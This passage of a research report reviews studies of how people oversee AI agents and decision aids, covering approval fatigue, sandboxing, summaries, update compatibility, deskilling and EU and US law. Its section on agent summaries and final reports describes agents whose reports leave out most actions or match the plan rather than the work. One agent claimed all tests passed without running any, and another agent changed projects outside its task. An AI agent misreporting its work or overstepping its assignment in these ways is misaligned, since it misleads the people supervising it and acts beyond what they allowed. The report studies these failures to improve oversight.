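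Fifty-nine requests at 33 seconds each would take more than half an hour. *Approval fatigue* sets in when people face so many requests, nearly all harmless, that they stop reading them, much as clinicians dismiss alerts that are usually false. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about approval requests, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so they probably overstate how carefully people read requests.

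*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent permission requests is often an automated reviewer over which users have little or no control. Rules that users write themselves have not worked well so far. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, people's own rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than either step-by-step approval or automated review. People mostly set their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a request appeared, and then approved most of the unwanted actions.

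A more promising way to reduce requests for approval is to let the agent work freely in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84 per cent. For the requests that remain, Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the action can be undone, and how.

### Approving every step or only the irreversible ones

An example with illustrative numbers shows what a supervisor might gain from seeing fewer requests. In a month, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are irreversible. Ten of the irreversible actions are mistakes, and so are 200 of the others. If the supervisor has to approve every action, she spends 3 seconds on each and stops 10 per cent of the mistakes. If she has to approve only the irreversible actions, she spends 45 seconds on each and stops 60 per cent of the mistakes among them.

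| | Every step | Irreversible steps only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 500 | 5 |
| Requests per month | 10,000 | 100 |
| Time spent per month | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Share of requests that are mistakes | 2.1% | 10% |
| Irreversible mistakes stopped, of 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Reversible mistakes stopped, of 200 | 20 | 0 |

If she gave every step 45 seconds, she would need 125 hours a month. By approving only the irreversible steps, she stops 5 more irreversible mistakes and lets through 20 more reversible ones. That is worthwhile if an irreversible mistake does more than four times as much harm as a reversible one. She also saves about seven hours, which she can spend looking for the reversible mistakes in the finished work.

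The result depends heavily on the supervisor stopping 60 per cent of the irreversible mistakes they are shown. Anthropic's testers rejected only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, so cutting the number of requests is unlikely to be enough, and the remaining requests also have to make the consequences clear. The system also has to recognize which steps are irreversible. If it wrongly treats 3 of the 10 irreversible mistakes as reversible, the supervisor never sees them and stops about 4 instead of 6.

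The automated check in Claude Code lets most actions proceed and blocks risky ones. As a result, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Users therefore depend more on what they can learn when they come back.

### Summaries, lists of changes and final reports

A summary lets a supervisor who has been away catch up quickly, but it may leave out the step that went wrong. For example, "Compared ticket prices" could describe both an agent that found the youth price and one that guessed it.

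In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge an agent's finished tasks using three kinds of summary. People recognized a wrong result 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a written account linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed for each kind of summary, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted wrong results often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

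The researchers then built a display based on the checklist and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A list of assumptions still seems worth including because it could show that a price was guessed, provided the agent records the guess.

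A list of changes shows exactly what the agent added, edited or deleted. It comes from a record of the files, not from the agent's own account. In the survey, 74 per cent of practitioners said they review changes by hand. Such a list can reveal that the agent has gone beyond its task. One interviewee asked an agent to change a single project and found that it had changed others in the same workspace. But a list of changed files leaves out actions such as sending a message, and it doesn't identify what the agent failed to do. It can also be too long to read.

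The final report is the agent's own account of what it did and achieved. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports contained a median of four claims and mentioned about one action in eleven. Reports need to be brief, since one that covered all 59 actions would be useless, but the supervisor can't tell from the report which claims are backed by evidence. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files and never run a test. Supervisors also can't treat a thin report as a warning sign, because the share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later corrected the agent's code than in other sessions.

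When an agent had departed from its plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more than the actual work. A supervisor who checks the report against the plan may therefore find that they agree even though the agent did something else. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and editing, so it shows a tendency across many sessions but can't show that a particular report is false.

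Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any result an agent claims if its log contains no action that verified the result. If an agent reported "All tests pass" without running any tests, for example, the claim would carry a note that no tests were run. Simple rules can handle clear cases like this one, but language models may be too lenient when judging the rest. When the researchers had a model compare 99 claims with the logs, it accepted 66, while a person accepted 36.

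### How closely people check an agent's work

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step. But people interrupt for many reasons, including that Claude is slow, so the figures don't show how many mistakes they catch.

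*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) measured this directly. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. Some didn't realize they had stopped checking until something went wrong.

In the experiment that followed, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the supplied checks caught in two others, and had a hidden error that they missed in the last two. Although the researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which there were results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

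Most of them had made an effort to check:

| What participants did | Tasks with a hidden error (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the supplied ones | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognized the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without a targeted check. The largest drop-off was between making any check and making a relevant one. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A display that lists the requirements no test has covered might therefore help more than a general reminder to be careful, though the study didn't test such a display.

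Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed a task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the difference needs to be replicated. The overall rate of 28 errors fixed out of 71 is also specific to these tasks. The researchers planted the errors, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task. People might find fewer errors in larger projects, where there is more code to read.

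In another October 2026 study, *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people at an Italian technical university, most of them computer science students, how much control they would give up to an AI. Each participant answered seven questions about short videos, saw an AI's answer to each, rated their trust in it and chose how they would use the AI on a similar task. Across the 392 trials, participants chose to use the AI and verify its work in 58.7 per cent, to do without it in 29.1 per cent and to leave the task to it entirely in 12.2 per cent. Even when their trust was high, they chose to verify the AI's work or do without it 79 per cent of the time.

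These answers are only intentions, since participants didn't hand over any work. Saying they would verify it also took no effort. The hidden errors in the programming tasks show that people can check an agent's work and still miss its mistakes, so a promise to verify may be worth little.

Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording *delegation traces* while people work. A trace would show how much of the task a person hands over, what she inspects or corrects, and whether she notices problems and takes back control. They haven't yet tested the idea. A product team could try it on old tasks with known errors. If supervisors never open the list of changes, the team should look at when and how prominently it appears. If they open it and still miss the error, the team should change the list.

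## Maintaining good reliance and human skill after release

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session. After release, a user may see an AI succeed and fail thousands of times, and she gradually learns when to follow it. What she learns can be wrong, or can go out of date when the developer updates the AI. Her own skill may also fade if she practises less.

### Learning from experience

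A user's estimate of how often an AI is right should change with each outcome she sees. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compare people's estimates with those of a rational learner. If p is the learner's starting estimate and S is the number of cases that estimate is worth, then after c successes and f failures

new estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Suppose she starts at 70 per cent and S is 10. A failure on the first case lowers her estimate to 64 per cent. If the failure instead comes after 90 cases, of which the AI got 70 per cent right, it lowers her estimate by less than one point. Early outcomes therefore move even a rational user's estimate the most, and a lucky first week can leave her too trusting until she has seen more cases.

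Real people adjust less smoothly. In the data that Biswas and colleagues re-analysed, 240 people each worked through 30 cases on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each case they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of cases the estimate didn't change. On average, estimates moved about half as far as the rational learner's, but when they did change, they moved about 95 per cent as far. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone ignored the outcome, because a person who rounds to the nearest five would report no change after a small adjustment.

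People learn best from feedback that is quick and clear. A photographer sees straight away that automatic exposure has failed in snow. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and a loan officer never finds out whether an applicant she turned down would have repaid.

Rare weaknesses in an AI are hard for users to notice, even with perfect feedback. If one case in 50 is of a type that the AI gets wrong 40 per cent of the time, a user who handles 100 cases a week will see about two of these cases and about one error. The pooled records of 50 such users would contain about 100 of these cases after a week, so a designer can often find a weakness long before users do.

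### Feedback and explanations together

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have underestimated what people and AI can achieve together because most experiments give people little chance to learn. It re-analyses the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback in any condition.

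The table shows average synergy with and without feedback. A 95 per cent credible interval is the range that has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value, given the statistical model.

| | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All studies, feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
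| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Only the estimate in the third row is clearly different from zero. The data therefore don't establish that explanations with feedback produce synergy, but they suggest that explanations work better with feedback than without it (a difference of 0.60, interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback had no clear association with synergy.

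Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn to verify the AI's reliability. For example, a user who keeps seeing the correct answer might notice that the AI's explanations mention the background of an image when the AI is wrong. Feedback did not help without explanations, which suggests that it taught people more than whether they or the AI had the better record.

The evidence is correlational because none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback. The few that gave feedback may have used easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues found results in the same direction when they adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time. In three studies with data on each case, people learned to follow a better-performing AI over time, but only when the display gave them informative signals. A designer who can supply correct answers during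 training could test the effect of feedback directly by giving it to half of the trainees and then comparing both groups on new cases.

### Telling users where the AI fails

Designers can tell users about a weakness they already know of, so that users don't have to discover it themselves. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people controlled a changing process with an AI's help. People who had read about a specific weakness of the AI did better than people who hadn't, especially when the AI was wrong. Reading about the weakness didn't lower their trust once they had used the system, which should reassure companies that fear disclosure will put users off.

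A description of the AI's weaknesses has to be specific enough for users to act on. Users who know that the AI often misreads blurred scans can check those scans themselves, but a warning that it can make mistakes applies to every case and doesn't help them decide which to check. A more general self-assessment may offer no advantage over a confidence figure. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people without AI classified 78.0 per cent of items correctly, compared with 81.5 per cent for people who had the AI and saw its self-assessment, and 82.5 per cent for people who had the AI and saw its confidence.

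### Learning caution from a cautious AI

An AI's confidence figures can also change how sure people are of their own judgements. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in photographs were cancerous. They first practised on 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 with no feedback and no AI predictions.

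Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was about 94 per cent accurate, in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy because its developers had trained it on human probability judgements. Another saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, and the third saw only its verdicts.

Calibration error, measured as a mean squared gap, fell from about 0.06 to 0.04 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other groups. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

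The researchers propose that people copied the AI's general level of certainty. The novices were right about 70 per cent of the time, yet nearly half of their early answers were either 10 per cent or lower or 90 per cent or higher. A well-calibrated AI that is right 94 per cent of the time also has to give mostly extreme figures, so it didn't show novices the doubt they needed, but the cautious AI did. People who used the cautious AI don't seem to have learned which cells deserved more doubt, because their ability to tell the two types apart improved no more than in the other groups.

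If this explanation is right, the same display could harm someone who is already too cautious. The experiment covered only one task in one session, so the benefit may not last. For live decisions, users still need to know the AI's real chance of being right. The researchers oppose secretly misreporting it. They suggest treating a figure meant for teaching as a separate feature that the designer discloses.

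### When an update moves the errors

An update can make a user's hard-won knowledge wrong. Take an invented AI that reads 1,000 scans. The user would get 75 per cent of any type right alone, and she has learned to ignore the AI on blurred scans and follow it on the rest. The new version is better overall but worse on children's scans:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on 800 ordinary scans | 760 | 784 |
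| AI right on 100 blurred scans | 45 | 98 |
| AI right on 100 children's scans | 95 | 40 |
| **AI alone, all scans** | 900 | 922 |
| **User with her old habits** | 930 | 899 |
| **User who has learned the new errors** | not applicable | 957 |

The AI gives 22 more correct answers, but the user gives 31 fewer until she learns to trust the AI on blurred scans and doubt it on children's scans.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) produced this effect in a game, described in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on whether objects were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they chose to get a certain answer instead. The AI was correct 80 per cent of the time and failed on a recognizable type of object, such as blue squares. Halfway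 through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85 per cent.

When the update only removed errors, so that the AI failed on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, people's earnings rose. When it introduced new errors, people earned less than those whose AI had stayed at 80 per cent accuracy. Their earnings recovered as they learned the new pattern of errors, but these people saw the result of every round. Users who seldom receive feedback would probably take much longer to adjust.

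Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

They then retrained models that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. Accuracy improved, but compatibility was only 40 to 76 per cent. Developers can raise compatibility by adding an extra penalty in training for errors on cases that the old version got right. In these tests, doing so could often raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, though reaching high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

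The score is an average, so a designer should also calculate it for each type of case. In the invented example, the old version was right on 900 scans. The new version could get as few as 55 of those wrong, which would give an overall score of 94 per cent, but all 55 would be children's scans, where the user has stopped checking the system's answers.

Users may not notice such a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update made it worse, and another in which simply telling people about an update helped repair trust after failures. A notice that lists the types of case where the AI has improved or got worse would give users more to act on than a new version number.

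### Whether people lose their skill

People who let an AI do a task get less practice at it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the short-term effect in randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the second experiment, participants practised on 11 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then tried three more without it. Those who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, and the others solved 77 per cent (p = 0.019). The first experiment found a larger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its exclusion rules had removed more weak solvers from the group without AI.

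How people used the AI seems to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had scored similarly on a pretest, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the result. Participants also earned nothing extra for right answers. The group without AI had just solved the practice problems themselves, so the gap between them and the AI users may reflect missed practice more than any loss of existing skill.

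Other studies have mostly found similar results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse without it, and that a tutor designed to support students' own work largely prevented this harm. A study of 26,811 Chinese students estimated that those who adopted AI got higher marks on homework but lower marks in closed-book exams. However, a 2024 experiment detected no later loss of skill.

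These are mostly studies of learners. The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out possible growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared 795 procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points).

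The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". But the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, and other things changed between the periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

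Two other objections are weaker than they look. The patients differed between the periods, but the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the average number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly (p = 0.071), but it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but there were too few to rule out a sizeable change.

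A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
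| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was a rise in the detection rate of less experienced doctors while they used the AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' rate after the AI was removed wasn't clearly different from their starting rate. The results for experienced doctors don't fit well with a lasting drop as large as the Polish one. But the AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it.

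The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, although doctors' growing experience could have hidden a decline.

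Whether AI helps a clinic find more adenomas overall also depends on how often doctors will work without it. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. If AI adds 8 points when it is on, but getting used to it lowers doctors' unassisted detection by 6 points, the clinic finds more adenomas overall once the AI runs in more than about 43 per cent of procedures. This threshold is rough because the two effects come from different groups of patients. If doctors in some of the trials had already grown used to AI, their unassisted detection would also have been lower, making the benefit of AI look too large.

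One proposed safeguard for human skill is regular practice with the AI switched off, which the European Society for Organ Transplantation recommends in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. Each unassisted case may lose the AI's benefit, so this practice is easiest to justify where the AI could fail or doctors must sometimes work without it. Practicing on old cases avoids that loss.

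### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

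These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The 2028 date applies to many medical devices.

Awareness alone may not achieve much, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about automation errors prevented only some of those errors. A company that wants effective oversight has to measure whether people catch the AI's mistakes.

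American law puts more weight on whether the user can check the advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so an AI that looks for adenomas is still a device. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance in January 2026 and now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The clinician must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation, but people often don't use the checks available to them, as the low click rates on chatbots' sources show.

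### A monitoring routine

A designer can monitor reliance, the AI and users' skill with the following routine:

1. **Log each case.** Record the AI's version, answer and confidence, what the user saw and when, whether she opened the evidence, her final answer and the time she took. If she answers before seeing the advice, record that answer too, since the two reliance rates require it.
2. **Establish the right answer for a random sample.** Outcomes often come to light only when someone acts on a case. If doctors biopsy only what they or the AI flag, the log will contain few of the growths that both missed.
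3. **Plant test cases.** As in the tests before release, use the AI's real mistakes on old cases. Choose mistakes by the current version, especially confident ones and ones on types of case that users trust. Mix in plenty of right answers, or users will learn to reject whatever they see in a test.
4. **Test people without the AI.** Give each user some old cases with the AI switched off, and compare her accuracy with her results before release.
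5. **Test every update before release.** Run both versions on the same cases, calculate compatibility for each type, and tell users where the errors have moved.

Users should know that the tests take place and are meant to judge the design. If they expect a penalty for each mistake, they may check test cases far more carefully than real ones.

The results point to different remedies:

| What changes | Likely cause | First response |
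|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy or calibration falls | A new version or a different mix of cases | Correct the confidence figures, warn users, or return to the old version |
| Users accept more planted errors | They have stopped checking, or the check takes too long | Redesign the check and time it again |
| Users reject more right answers | A recent visible failure, or too many false alarms | Show the AI's current record and review the alerts |
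| Users do worse without the AI | Less practice | Add practice without it, and offer hints before answers |
| Users with the AI do worse than the AI alone or than they do unaided | The division of work no longer suits them | Reconsider which cases need both |

The team should decide what result will trigger a redesign before it sees any results. Suppose 50 users each see two planted errors a month, or 100 in total. A drop from 60 caught one month to 55 the next could easily be chance, but a drop to 40 would be hard to explain by chance and should trigger a redesign. Where a single missed error could kill someone, the team should investigate after the first miss. It should also repeat the original comparison of displays once users have experience, because the evidence that helped beginners did not clearly help the practised fact-checkers.
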